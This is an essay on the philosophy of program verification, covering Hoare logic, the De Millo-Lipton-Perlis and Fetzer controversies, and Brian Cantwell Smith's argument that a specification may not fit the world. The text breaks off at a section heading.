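# William Rapaport on program verification, Fetzer and the limits of correctness

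## What it means to prove a program correct

Program verification means proving by logic, without running a program, that the program satisfies its specification, which is a formal statement of what the program should achieve but not how. Most programmers instead gain confidence in their programs by running them on a variety of cases and checking the results. A proof can cover all the cases at once, but computer scientists and philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether it can also assure anyone that the program will do what people want.

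William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, covered this dispute in a course he taught from 2004 to 2010. Its reading list, *Can Programs Be Verified?*, has forty entries, starting with a 1949 paper by Alan Turing. Rapaport later published a textbook, *Philosophy of Computer Science* (Wiley, 2023). Its fifteenth chapter, *Computer Programs as Mathematical Objects*, is about whether there is a way to prove logically that a program "works".

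### What "works" might mean

A program that works must at least finish running. One might also require that it not crash, say by dividing by zero, and that its output be correct. Rapaport's most demanding sense of the word also requires that the program do what somebody intended it to do. He compares this to a television cooking contest in which the judges sometimes eliminate a chef for calling a dish a puttanesca when it contains something that no puttanesca should, even though the dish may be delicious.

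Even the requirement that a program finish is hard to check in general. Turing's halting problem shows that no single program can tell, for every program, whether it will stop, though a proof may be possible for a particular program. Whether a program's output is correct depends on which function the program is supposed to compute. The philosopher Jeff Buechner, whom Rapaport quotes, observes that a machine computing one function normally may at the same time be breaking down in the computation of another, and that nobody can tell which from the output alone. The specification settles this by stating which function is intended. A proof of correctness shows that the program meets its specification. Whether the specification captures what anyone wanted is a separate question, which Brian Cantwell Smith emphasized in 1985.

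### Valid proofs and sound ones

A formal proof is a sequence of propositions. It begins with axioms, which are usually truths of logic, and premises, which are assumptions about the subject. Every later line follows from earlier ones by a rule of inference, and the last line is the theorem. In modus ponens, the best-known rule, "Q" follows from "if P then Q" and "P".

A proof is valid if each step applies a rule correctly and the rules never lead from truths to a falsehood. It is sound if it is valid and its axioms and premises are true. "Every number in this machine is even; the number 3 is in this machine; therefore 3 is even" is valid but unsound. Rapaport likens such an argument to a correct program given garbage as input. He also objects to the common phrase "proved to be true", because a proof shows only that the theorem is true if the axioms and premises are, and much of the later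 dispute is about whether they are true.

James Fetzer, the philosopher who argued in 1988 that nobody can prove the correctness of a program running on a physical machine, matched a program's input with the axioms of a proof, its output with the theorem, and the program itself with the rules of inference. Rapaport rejects this scheme because verifying a program would then mean proving rules of inference, which can't be proved because they aren't propositions. In the scheme he settles on, the program corresponds to the whole proof. The input still corresponds to the axioms and the output to the theorem, but the rules correspond to computable functions. Modus ponens, for example, is a function that returns "Q" when given "if P then Q" and "P". A verified program then corresponds to a valid proof, and verifying a program is like checking somebody's proof line by line. This establishes only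 validity, since soundness also depends on what the prover assumed at the start.

### A small program, proved

To prove a program correct, the verifier annotates each instruction S in the form {P} S {Q}. This means that if the precondition P is true before the computer executes S, the postcondition Q will be true afterward. The verifier then shows that the postcondition of each instruction implies the precondition of the next, so that a chain of inferences leads from the input to the output. The method goes back to Robert Floyd, who applied it to flowcharts in 1967, and Tony Hoare, who applied it to the text of programs in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969).

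Suppose a dinner host wants a program that takes the number of guests, adds the host, and calculates how many forks to lay at two per person. Let x hold the number of people and y the number of forks. The sign := means that the machine calculates the right-hand side and stores the result under the name on the left.

```
x := x + 1
y := 2 × x
```

For three guests the specification demands that y end up as 8. To find the annotations, it is easiest to work backwards with Hoare's axiom of assignment: whatever is to be true of a variable after an assignment must be true of the right-hand side before it. If y is to be 8 after the second instruction, then 2 × x must be 8 before it, so x must be 4. If x is to be 4 after the first instruction, then x + 1 must be 4 before it, so x must be 3. That is the input. Written forwards, the annotated program is {x = 3} x := x + 1 {x = 4}, followed by {x =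 4} y := 2 × x {y = 8}, and the proof goes like this:

| Line | Statement | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x is 3 | Assumption about the input |
| 2 | If x is 3 and the machine executes x := x + 1, then x is 4 | Axiom of assignment and arithmetic |
| 3 | The machine executes x := x + 1 | Assumption about the machine |
| 4 | x is 4 | Lines 1, 2 and 3 |
| 5 | If x is 4 and the machine executes y := 2 × x, then y is 8 | Axiom of assignment and arithmetic |
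| 6 | The machine executes y := 2 × x | Assumption about the machine |
| 7 | y is 8 | Lines 4, 5 and 6 |

With n in place of 3, the same seven lines prove that y is 2(n + 1) for any number of guests. A test could not prove this, because a program that computes n² − 1 would also output 8 for three guests.

Lines 1, 3 and 6 are plainly assumptions. Lines 2 and 5 also depend on the machine, because they hold only if its arithmetic matches the arithmetic of the proof. Hoare illustrates this with a toy machine whose only integers are 0, 1, 2 and 3. When a sum is too large, its designers may let the program fail to complete, keep the largest number available, or start again from zero. The host with three guests would then get no answer, three forks, or zero forks, depending on their choice. The proof is still valid, but one of its premises is false on this machine.

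Hoare also warns that the notation describes a program's result only "provided that" the program terminates. His example program divides x by y through repeated subtraction. To divide 7 by 2, it subtracts 2 three times and stops with quotient 3 and remainder 1. He proves that whenever the program stops, the remainder is smaller than y, and the quotient times y, plus the remainder, equals x. If the program is given 7 and 0, it subtracts zero forever, but the theorem still holds because it covers only runs that end. Proving that a program halts requires a separate argument.

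### Hoare's hope and the 1979 attack

On this basis Hoare called programming "an exact science", in which one can in principle deduce all the properties of a program, and all the consequences of executing it in a given environment, from its text. He added that someone must also establish that the hardware and the compiler, which translates the program into machine instructions, are correct, and that even then the reliability of the electronics limits confidence in the results. His proof for the division program, which has four assignments and a loop, takes twelve lines, and he called it "excessively tedious". But testing often took more than half the time spent on a project, and he expected the rising cost of errors to make proof worthwhile in the end.

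De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, replied that verification was bound to fail at its main purpose of giving people confidence. They start with mathematicians, who they say hardly ever write out formal deductions. Someone who has found a proof explains it to colleagues at a blackboard, then circulates a draft. Referees read it, and other people restate the result, generalise it and use it in their own work. Along the way, people come to believe the result and catch mistakes, though sometimes slowly. Kempe's proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw.

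De Millo and colleagues imagine a programmer who gives 300 lines of code to an automatic verifier and comes back some hours later to 20,000 lines of proof and the word "VERIFIED". No community of readers will work through those lines, so the programmer must either accept the proof on faith or reject it. Real programs also change all the time, and De Millo and colleagues see no reason to think that a proof would still hold after a single line was changed.

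They largely agree with Rapaport about the analogy. They too match the program with the proof, and they match verification with the complete formal demonstration that mathematicians imagine behind a proof but never write. They disagree with him about whether anyone needs to write that demonstration for programs.

### The replies

According to Rapaport, William Scherlis and Dana Scott argued in 1983 that formalisation matters more in computing than in mathematics because "computers do not run 'informal' programs". A mathematician can rely on readers to fill gaps in an argument, but a computer will not fill gaps in a program. Scherlis and Scott wanted programmers to build program and proof together in stages, showing that each step preserves correctness. They did not defend writing a 20,000-line proof for a finished program.

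Deriving the program from the specification in steps considerably weakens the complaint about length, since a person can read each step. But it is open to another of De Millo and colleagues' objections, that agreement between program and specification is worth something only if people arrived at the two independently. A programmer who derives the program from the specification gives up that check. The derivation is still valuable because it rules out coding errors, but it carries any mistake in the specification into the program.

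Other replies had come sooner. Edsger Dijkstra, who had seen an earlier version, called it "a very ugly paper" in *A political pamphlet from the Middle Ages* and answered that everyone knew of cases in which a proof had dramatically raised confidence in a piece of software. Most of the journal's readers seem to have been delighted with the attack, judging by the letters printed in November 1979 as *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*, but Leslie Lamport objected. He wrote that a program without a demonstration of its correctness has the status of a conjecture, and that he did not believe in deciding theorems by "a general election". But he asked programmers to meet only the fallible, human standard of proof that mathematicians use, which gives the critics part of what they wanted.

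A much longer letter, from a believer in verification, took up the taunt that nobody would ever run into a friend's office with one. The writer had done so. A colleague could not explain why a certain program for sorting 100 numbers ever stops. It swaps neighbours that are out of order and then steps back a place, so that its position in the list, I, wanders up and down. To prove that such a loop ends, one looks for a whole number that never falls below zero and shrinks on every pass. A mile down the interstate it came to the writer to count all the pairs of numbers that stand in the wrong order, neighbours or not, and the writer rushed back to tell the colleague. That count alone will not quite do, because it shrinks only when there is a swap. A little experimentation then turned up a number that works: twice the count, minus I, plus 99. When there is no swap, I goes up by one and the total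 drops by 1. A swap removes one out-of-order pair and so takes off 2, of which the step back restores only 1. (At the front of the list there is no room to step back, I goes up instead, and the total drops by 3.)

It is a good story, though what the writer carried back was the idea of the proof. In the same letter, the writer concedes that nobody can read the formal version and compares it with the machine code a compiler produces, which programmers don't read either because they trust the compiler. I think later practice adopted this answer, but it moves the question of trust from the proof to the program that checks it. In the same batch of letters, Harvey Abramson of the University of British Columbia asked what would happen if someone applied a verifier to itself, and why anyone should believe the result if it came out "Verified". De Millo and colleagues' own account of mathematics suggests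 a partial answer. People come to trust a theorem by using it, and a checker that many people use on many proofs can earn trust in the same way, as no single 20,000-line proof could.

### What verification has achieved since

In *A Polemical Overreach?*, Lipton (2019) recalls that when Harry Lewis of Harvard chose the paper for a collection of 46 classics of computer science, one of his colleagues complained of its "polemical overreach". Some of its predictions did overreach, including that the message would never read "VERIFIED" and that nobody could verify a system large and flexible enough for any real-world task.

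The seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system, is a counterexample to the critics' claim that such a proof was impossible. According to the operating-systems blog microkerneldude, it has 8,500 lines of code and 165,000 lines of handwritten proof, and the verification itself took 11 person-years. The usual figure of 20 includes libraries of proofs that other projects can reuse. That is about 19 lines of proof for each line of code, compared with 67 for the critics' imaginary programmer. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, describe machine-checkable proof that reaches down to the binary code, so no one has to assume that the compiler is correct. The critics were right that the proof would be far too long for an ordinary reader, but wrong that this would make it worthless, because a machine checks it.

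Critics of program verification were also right that most software could become fairly dependable without proofs, which embarrassed their opponents more. Hoare admitted in a 1996 paper, quoted by the computer scientist Regehr, that the problem of program correctness had "turned out to be far less serious than predicted." The case for proof now rests on cost and on the example of other engineers. De Millo and colleagues had said that nobody can deduce logically that a bridge will stand. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) borrows Rival and Yi's comparison of program analysis to Newtonian mechanics, which lets engineers assess beforehand whether a machine or building will work as intended.

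Rapaport discusses two complaints from the 1979 paper, that proofs are tedious and that they breed overconfidence, and he takes the second much more seriously. He answers the first by saying that proving theorems in mathematics is tedious too, and that people are devising ways to automate the work. The comparison with mathematics is too quick, because the critics were more concerned that nobody would read the proofs than that writing them is dull. His point about automation does address that concern.

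Rapaport thinks overconfidence is the more serious problem, and there is evidence for this. De Millo and colleagues quote the designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verification, who made no special provision for handling run-time errors because such errors "should not occur in verified programs". Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) is by a programmer who collects verified versions of leftpad, a tiny function that pads text on the left to a given length, and who had just read an article arguing that most of them, if not all, have bugs. Rapaport's own worry, which he credits to Fetzer, is that a programmer may have proved every line of a program and still have no reason to expect that the computer will not break down while executing it.

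## Fetzer's objection that a running program cannot be proved correct, and the replies

Fetzer, then at the University of Minnesota in Duluth, developed this worry into a full argument in *Program verification*, published in *Communications of the ACM* in September 1988. He argued that proof could not be a "completely reliable method for guaranteeing program performance", even in theory.

### The argument

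Fetzer reserves the word "algorithm" for an abstract procedure. He uses "program" for a physical thing that is loaded into a machine and causes it to behave in a certain way.

1. Algorithms are logical structures, so people can prove things about them by deduction alone.
2. A program that runs is a physical cause.
3. Any claim about how a machine will perform when it runs the program therefore needs empirical premises about that machine.
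4. So nobody can verify a running program absolutely. At best people can verify it relatively.

Absolute verification is proof from logical axioms alone, while relative verification also uses empirical premises. Rapaport points out that even absolute verification is relative to the axioms, though checking those doesn't require inspecting hardware.

Rapaport illustrates the argument with BEEP, a command in some programming languages for sounding a bell. The verifier cannot prove by logic that the bell works and so has to assume it as a premise. The annotated instruction then reads {The bell is in working order} BEEP {A sound is emitted}, and somebody still has to find out whether the precondition is true.

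The objection applies to every program, including those that don't use bells or printers. A programmer could replace every PRINT(x) with an assignment, p := x, and the program would no longer operate any outside device. But the assignment still requires the computer to change the bits in a physical register, and registers can fail just as bells can. The dinner host's program for counting forks contains only assignments, and its proof had to assume that the machine executes them.

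Fetzer accepts that there can be conclusive proofs about programs for abstract machines, which have no parts to break, and relative verification of programs on real machines. His readers understood him more harshly. In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), the logician Jon Barwise reports a summary of Fetzer's paper by three critics, Bevier, Smith and Young. They took Fetzer to argue that verification aims to guarantee the performance of programs by mathematics, that this is possible for algorithms but not for programs that a machine can execute, and that there is therefore little to gain and much to lose in pursuing guarantees that nobody can have. Fetzer called the summary reasonable, provided that supporters of verification did have the aim it described. Most of his critics denied that they had ever had that aim, or that failing to reach it mattered much, and did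 not dispute his reasoning about machines.

### The quarrel of 1989

In March 1989, Ardis, Basili and eight other computer scientists replied in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, calling the paper "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". One of them, David Gries, had written a textbook on developing programs together with their proofs. They said that Fetzer had attacked a straw man, since he cited nobody who claimed "conclusive absolute verification" as the goal. They also criticized his claim that assembly-language programs, which are close to a machine's own instructions, do not lend themselves to verification, and said he had ignored published proofs about compilers, operating systems and hardware. They wanted the editors to take more care over accuracy and to educate members about verification, including its limits. They did not ask for a retraction, but noted that the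 magazine had other sections for opinion.

Fetzer answered the signers in the same issue, calling them "The Gang of Ten". He wrote that he was attacking Hoare's account of verification, so his target was a straw man only if Hoare was one. He conceded that his sentence about assembly language "may be literally false", but said that such programs are no easier to verify than any others. His example had been software that reprograms a cruise missile in flight, and he invited the signers to ride along and demonstrate their proofs. He argued that the compilers and operating systems they mentioned are also physical things when they run, so any proof about them is relative. He also denied having called verification useless, saying only that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee performance.

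The editor in chief, Peter Denning, defended the decision to publish. Four well-known computer scientists had reviewed the paper, and Fetzer had revised it four times. It had gone to the editor for social aspects of computing rather than the editor for dependable computing, because Fetzer had presented it as a philosophical treatment of verification and social processes.

The reading list for Rapaport's course, Philosophy of Computer Science, records five more letters in March, three in April and four in July, as well as an April article by John Dobson and Brian Randell. Fetzer replied to the March and April letters in the same issues.

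Several writers said that Fetzer's paper told them nothing new. James Pleasant complained, in a letter that Rapaport quotes, that Fetzer wrote "as though advocates of verification thought otherwise". Paul Conte compared the thesis to something most children learn by the age of ten, that a broken oven thermostat may burn the cookies however perfect the recipe. These are odd objections to the argument, because the writers accept its conclusion and dispute only whether it deserved a sixteen-page paper.

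Lawrence Paulson, Avra Cohn and Michael Gordon of Cambridge gave a better reply, which was that most systems do not need to work perfectly. If a part breaks, someone can replace it and run the job again, but a mistake in the program will produce the same wrong answer on the new part. So there is good reason to remove programming mistakes by proof even if the hardware can still fail. But Rapaport notes that their letter made an exception for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan for a computer-controlled missile defence. Nobody can run a missile defence again after it has failed, so for a system like that Fetzer's point is more than a truism.

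### McCarthy and the landing aeroplanes

John McCarthy, who had proposed treating programs as mathematical objects in the early 1960s, drafted a reply that September. In *The Very Idea of Program Verification* he lists ways a verified program can still go wrong. The machine may fail, or its manual may describe it incorrectly. The compiler or the proof checker may have errors. The specification may not describe what the customer wanted. Machine failure did not trouble him much, since "we would be a lot better off" if machine error were the usual reason for failure.

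McCarthy also thought the dispute was confused because people did not distinguish two kinds of specification. He borrowed names for them from the philosophy of language, which separates commanding someone to do something (an illocutionary act) from getting them to do it (a perlocutionary one). For example, a program that controls landings at an airport receives requests to land, puts the aeroplanes in order, and clears each one after the one ahead has left the runway. Its illocutionary specification relates the messages it receives to the messages it sends, and whether the program meets it is a purely mathematical question. Its perlocutionary specification is that the aeroplanes land safely, which also depends on accurate sensors, working radios, obedient pilots, sound aeroplanes, and no stray aircraft outside the system.

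McCarthy's distinction allows a proof of safe landing, given a theory of how pilots and aeroplanes behave. The proof shows that the program sends the right messages and that, if the theory is true, those messages bring the aeroplanes down safely. Fetzer would call this relative verification, and McCarthy called it applied mathematics. But the distinction does not fully answer the BEEP example, because sending a message is itself a physical event, and a transmitter can fail after the program has computed the right message. McCarthy's illocutionary specification is purely mathematical only if "the program" means the program's text.

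He otherwise had little patience with Fetzer, and complained that neither Fetzer nor De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had considered the technical literature in any detail. Asked whether the magazine should have printed the paper, he said this was a matter of editorial taste. He added that people would also have been entertained by an article proving that aeroplanes were toys because they still couldn't cross the Atlantic after thirty years.

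### Did anyone believe it?

Hoare comes closest to holding the view Fetzer attacks, though not very close. He wrote of establishing the correctness of hardware "with mathematical certainty", which sounds like the claim Fetzer denies, but he made an exception for the electronics in the same sentence. He evidently thought that people could prove the design of the hardware correct, even though its parts might still break.

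The quotations that made Hoare look more extreme were incomplete. Richard Dudley, a mathematician at MIT, wrote to Barwise in 1990 that Barwise's version of Hoare's famous sentence about deducing all the consequences of executing a program omitted the phrase "in any given environment". Barwise admitted that he had copied the sentence from Fetzer without checking the original. Fetzer told him that earlier drafts had included an ellipsis, which had somehow disappeared. Dudley also found that Fetzer had quoted Hoare's 1986 declaration that computers are mathematical machines and programs are mathematical expressions, but had left out what came next, where Hoare says of these principles that "all the actual evidence is against them".

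Barwise replied that the missing phrase does not settle what Hoare meant, because computer scientists use "environment" both for the surroundings of a real machine and for a certain abstract object. That is fair, but it leaves Fetzer with an ambiguous sentence as his main evidence.

The ten signers denied that verification was ever meant to guarantee absolutely that a machine will execute a program correctly. Rapaport observes that this can mean either that verification guarantees correct execution only relative to certain premises, or that it absolutely guarantees something other than execution. Fetzer accepts both. Rapaport is right about the logic, but the signers' complaint was partly historical. They objected that Fetzer had attributed to their field a belief its members did not hold. Their agreement with him about machines supports that complaint.

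Still, people did write as if they held it. Dobson and Randell thought that supporters of verification had oversold their work, and Barwise found the literature far from clear about whether its theorems concern real computers or mathematical models of them. The confusion seems to have lasted. The historian of computing Edgar Daylight accuses a more recent group of verification researchers, Appel and colleagues, of conflating the text that represents a mathematical program with the electronic version inside a machine.

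The disagreement about testing was more substantial. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025), Paulson writes that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks verification would let us abandon testing altogether. McCarthy comes close to this view in his draft, where he says the goal of program verification is to eliminate testing programs on cases. He can't have meant that nobody would ever need to test a machine, because machine failure is first on his own list of risks. But he did expect proof to replace the usual practice of trying a program on various inputs, and Fetzer thought this was dangerous when lives were at stake.

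Fetzer made his position much clearer in February 1990, when he posted a list of theses to an internet newsgroup under the title *Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views*. He denied that proofs can conclusively guarantee performance, and that they should be the only or even the principal method for assessing reliability. He had "no doubt" that they should be one method among several. He thought one could rely on proof alone for a Nintendo game, but not for radiation therapy. Charlie Martin, who had been heatedly defending verification against him, replied that he could disagree with "effectively none of it". In another post from the same dispute, Fetzer insisted that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics, which is what McCarthy said it was.

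Ralph Johnson of the University of Illinois was harder to satisfy. He pointed out that nothing conclusively guarantees performance, and testing certainly doesn't. Calling proofs "inconclusive" therefore holds them to a standard that no method meets, and hides the fact that they can show a program is free of simple coding errors. Johnson seems right, because Fetzer's argument shows that proof needs empirical support but gives no reason to prefer testing to proof.

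### Barwise's attempt at peace

Barwise saw the dispute as a case of an old puzzle about how mathematics can tell us anything about the physical world. A theorem proved about a model holds of the real thing to the extent that the model fits it, and there is usually no way to prove the fit. People come to trust a model because they built the thing it describes or because its predictions keep coming true, and Barwise thought the models of computers used in verification were in "above average shape" on both counts. He therefore accepted Fetzer's point about certainty but rejected his pessimism. Bevier, Smith and Young had gone further, arguing that denying any relation between a physical AND gate and the logical function it computes amounts to denying that physical science is possible.

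Barwise blamed much of the trouble on what he called the Fallacy of Identification, which is mistaking a mathematical model for the thing it models. Fetzer avoided this mistake about computers but, Barwise thought, made it about proofs by assuming that a real proof is a formal one. Mathematicians often prove one case and remark that the others follow by symmetry, and Barwise knew of no formal system with a rule that general. An automatic checker might therefore reject a good proof about a program.

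Rapaport adopts Barwise's conclusion that the two sides were talking about different things and that their positions might even be consistent. Fetzer meant physical machines, while the verifiers meant abstract programs. Barwise also wanted models of a computer's users and surroundings, a point he took from Brian Cantwell Smith.

### A specification that nothing can violate

Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld, believed he could refute Fetzer in two lines. In *Fetzer* (2019) he supposes that a program's specification is logically equivalent to TRUE, such as "Either the bell rings or it does not". Every program meets this specification, including one running on a real machine, and the proof takes a single step of propositional logic. So a running program can be verified with no empirical premises.

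This refutes the literal claim that nobody can verify any running program absolutely. Fetzer could answer that he was talking about guarantees of performance, and that this specification guarantees none, since even an unplugged machine meets it. He could add that he had denied only that there is a "generally applicable" method, and that a method restricted to specifications that exclude nothing is not generally applicable. If a specification does exclude some behaviour that the machine is physically capable of, the verifier needs an empirical reason to think that the machine won't behave that way.

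Ladkin's example is more useful for showing where Fetzer's argument begins to apply. Ladkin complains that Fetzer left out specifications, and the answer does not refute this criticism. Whether a proof needs empirical premises, and which ones, depends on what the specification requires. For example, a proof that the program computes 8 depends on different parts of the equipment than a proof that the printer puts an 8 on paper.

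### Program, code and causal rules

In *Program and Code* (2022), Reiner Hähnle of the Technical University of Darmstadt proposed to end the confusion by using "program" for the mathematical object and "code" for what a machine executes. Fetzer's "programs" are therefore Hähnle's "code". Hähnle accuses Fetzer of showing that nobody can verify code and then fallaciously inferring that nobody can verify programs. By his own definitions, Fetzer does not make this inference, because he expressly allows conclusive proofs about the abstract object. The charge applies only to a reader who takes "program" in Fetzer's conclusion to mean what Hähnle means by it.

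Hähnle is more persuasive when he argues that the gap between program and code is small in practice. He says that compilers and loaders introduce very few errors, and that memory and communication systems detect and correct their own. These claims are empirical, so they fit Fetzer's account of relative verification, but they also suggest that the premises of such a verification are usually true.

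Hähnle admits that the two words are not enough. His example is a Java procedure that prints a whole number i and returns i + 1. Java stores such numbers in 32 bits, so the largest is 2³¹ − 1, and adding 1 to it gives −2³¹. A verifier can use this exact arithmetic or assume that integers have no limit. That assumption is generally incorrect, but most verification tools offer it as an option because exact arithmetic makes proofs about multiplication very hard. The print statement raises another problem. Java will always execute it, whether or not a printer is attached, and nobody can say precisely what it does without knowing the equipment. Hähnle concludes that a program needs an "application context", which settles what arithmetic to assume and whether printing matters. He grants that Fetzer's criticism applies without one.

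Rapaport makes a similar move with BEEP. A proof may use the rule that a working bell sounds on command. The proof is absolute if the rule is part of the definition of an abstract machine, and relative if the rule is an empirical claim about some actual machine. The absolute proof covers every machine that fits the definition, but whether a particular physical machine fits it remains an empirical question. One cannot settle that question by proving that a formal description of the hardware is accurate because, as Rapaport says, that would take another description to compare it with, and then another.

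The phrase "in working order" can obscure this because it has two possible meanings. If it means that the bell sounds whenever the machine executes BEEP, the annotation is true by definition, and the only uncertainty is whether the precondition holds. If it means that the bell passed inspection this morning, the annotation is a causal rule, which may be false by the afternoon because the bell could break after the inspection.

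Moving the problem is still worthwhile, because an engineer can test the bell without reading the program, and the same premise about the bell applies to every program that uses it. Some of Fetzer's critics suggested going further and stating causal rules only for logic gates and the physics of silicon. Engineers could then test a few kinds of gate instead of everything built from them, though someone would still have to check that the gates work together as the design assumes.

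### Proof as part of reliability

Rapaport sees the remaining problem as an engineering question about reliability. John von Neumann wrote in 1945 that any device has some finite probability of malfunctioning, and that in a long computation this may not be negligible. A machine that executes a billion instructions a second and gets one in a million billion wrong will make an error about every twelve days, however thoroughly its programs have been verified. Von Neumann suggested that a machine might detect its most common malfunctions and either stop or correct them. That helps, but the detection circuits can malfunction too. Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, assumed total reliability in his theory of symbol systems, while acknowledging that reliability is one of the physical limits on what any machine can compute.

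Dobson and Randell said in 1989 that a proof shows only that certain kinds of error are impossible. Ladkin, rereading their article thirty years later, found "a lot right" in it, especially the distinction between a property of a program and what anyone knows about that property. In practice, an engineer needs to know which errors the proof has excluded and how to look for the others.

Testing is a poor substitute for proof in ruling out logical errors. Paulson compares a computer to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew under it, which no ordinary test drive would reveal. But the developers of seL4, the verified operating-system kernel, still test it. Gerwin Klein told Paulson that they test code the proof assumes is correct, configurations it does not cover, timing, and how the kernel works with other software. They also test verified code to confirm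 that its interface is what they intended. Researchers found bugs in the unverified parts of CompCert, a largely verified C compiler, and Paulson says the evidence suggests that people do not find bugs in verified code.

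## Smith's objection that the specification may not fit the world

On 5 October 1960 a new American radar station at Thule, in Greenland, set off the highest level of alarm at the air defence headquarters in Colorado. The station, part of a system for detecting Soviet missiles crossing the Arctic, had detected the moon. Ray, in *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official Air Defense Command study, describes how the moon rose through the lower of the radar's two beams and, twenty minutes later, through the upper one. The staff treated the alarm as false because the computers gave no predictions of where any missiles would land. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, says accounts differ on how calm everyone was. Engineers soon found a way to keep the moon's echoes out of the computer, and then had to deal with false alarms from passing vehicles and satellites.

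Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher at Xerox and Stanford, began *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) with this alarm. He wrote the paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war at a congress that an international physicians' movement held in Budapest. The Defense Department had been spending millions of dollars on program verification, and some people were proposing systems that would decide within seconds whether to launch missiles. Smith asked whether everyone could sleep more easily if such systems were proved correct, and he answered no. He mentioned that nobody could yet verify programs of more than several hundred lines, while the planned missile defence would need at least ten million. But he set size aside because he thought a proof would fall short even for a program of manageable length.

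### How an omission gets past a proof

Smith says that before designers write a program, they form a model of the problem, which is a simplified picture of part of the world. For a program that gives drugs to patients, the model might include a patient's weight and the rate at which the body absorbs the drug. The designers then write both the specification and the program in terms of this model. Anything missing from the model is also missing from both of them, and its absence does not prevent a proof that the two agree.

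Models have to leave things out, since nobody could think or compute with one that contained everything. But the finished machine acts in the whole world, including the parts its designers ignored. Traffic lights that detect cars by their metal often fail to detect bicycles. Smith once saw a tractor get only halfway across a junction before the lights changed, because the designers had assumed faster traffic.

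Model theory, a branch of logic, covers only how a formal description corresponds to a model. Smith says no theory covers how a model corresponds to the world. He thinks this is partly because most formal techniques came from work on mathematics and physics. In mathematics the subject matter is itself made up of abstract structures, so the gap between model and world is hardly a problem.

According to Ray, the Air Force specified in November 1957 that the warning network should reject false alarms set off by meteors and atmospheric phenomena. Nobody seems to have thought of the moon. Even if a program had met that requirement, and a verifier had proved that it did, the moon would still have set off the alarm.

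It is less certain which part of the model was wrong. *BMEWS* (McManus 1996), a memoir by a technician who worked at Thule, maintains that the moon's echoes did not match the computer's criteria for missiles, since their angles and speeds were wrong, but that there were enough of them to overload it. The memoir is not entirely reliable, since it has the warnings going to Cheyenne Mountain, whereas Ray places the headquarters at Ent Air Force Base. If McManus is right, the designers' model of a missile was good enough, and their mistake was to assume that the radar would never receive so many echoes at once. That is still an assumption about the world, and a proof would have relied on it.

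Simulation has much the same weakness. A simulator is also built from a model, and if that is the model the programmers used, the simulated Arctic will leave out the moon too. Smith concludes that simulation tests only whether the program fits the model. That is slightly too strong, because a separate team might think of something the programmers forgot, but nobody can rely on that. A trial in real use tests the model too, but Smith hoped that a missile defence system would never have one.

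### Factoring 14

Smith's simplest example has nothing to do with radar. A programmer wants to split a number C into two factors and writes this specification:

Given a number C, produce numbers A and B such that A × B = C.

The program tries pairs of numbers until it finds two whose product is C, and the programmer proves that it meets the specification. Given 14, it ought to produce 2 and 7, but it produces 1 and 14. It will always produce 1 and C, because 1 × C = C. The proof is correct, but the programmer forgot to rule out the trivial answer.

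So the programmer adds that neither A nor B may be 1. This excludes 1 and 14, but the program can still satisfy its specification by producing −1 and −14, whose product is also 14.

Smith's example can be taken further than he takes it. The specification requires only "numbers", so ½ and 28 would also be a correct answer for 14. If it requires whole numbers greater than 1, the only answers for 14 are 2 and 7, in either order. But then 13 has no answer, and a program that keeps trying larger pairs will run forever. A verifier who uses Hoare's notation, which covers only runs that end, could still prove this program correct. The programmer therefore has to specify what should happen when C is prime.

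A single test exposed the first mistake because the person running it knew what the answer should be. Smith adds that people often discover such mistakes while attempting a proof, since the attempt forces them to spell out the model. He calls proofs "very useful" for this reason, but thinks it "somewhere between misleading and immoral" to say that they establish correctness. He calls what they do establish relative consistency, meaning that two formal descriptions agree. If the proof fails, either description may be wrong, and in practice people usually have to adjust both.

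Smith's argument also suggests that program and specification are rarely as independent as De Millo, Lipton and Perlis wanted them to be. Even if two teams write them without ever speaking to each other, both may understand the problem in the same way and leave out the same things.

Writing a more thorough specification does not solve the problem either. Smith imagines ordering a refrigerator under a contract that specifies its temperature, volume, power consumption and cost. A cool plastic bag might meet these terms, and so might a refrigerator that flings projectiles when someone opens the door. The contract can also be too strict. If a customer puts a running toaster inside, the temperature will leave the permitted range, though nobody would call the refrigerator defective. Whoever writes the contract would therefore have to describe proper use as well, and would never finish. Human readers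 of a contract fill in the rest with common sense, which the programs of 1985 did not have.

### Rapaport's house

Rapaport explains the two steps using Lucille Ball's childhood home in Celoron, New York. A photograph of the house serves as the model. A data structure then describes what the photograph shows, including wooden walls, a front door, five front windows and four front steps. Somebody could check every entry against the photograph, find no errors, and still not know whether the house has a back door. Rapaport considers skipping the photograph and describing the house directly, but says this would not help much because that description would also be partial.

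Rapaport also takes up Smith's question of whose intention a program has to satisfy. In Smith's example, the people want peace, and the president thinks this requires a strong defence. The Defense Department thinks a strong defence requires nuclear weapons, whose designers ask for systems to monitor radar signals. Finally, a technician must write a program that responds to the difference between two volts and four. The program may do exactly what the technician intended without making anyone safer. Rapaport quotes a similar warning from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who wrote in 1992 that mathematical argument can show that a design implements its specification, but not that the resulting system is "safe".

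To show what verification leaves out, Rapaport also quotes Newcombe and colleagues (2015) on code that faithfully implements a design that mishandles some rare situation. But Newcombe and colleagues were explaining why engineers at Amazon had begun to write formal specifications of their designs and have a machine check them. Formal methods can find a fault in a design if the model can represent the rare situation, such as two computers failing in an unlucky order, but not if the model omits what causes it, such as the moon in Smith's example.

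### The regress

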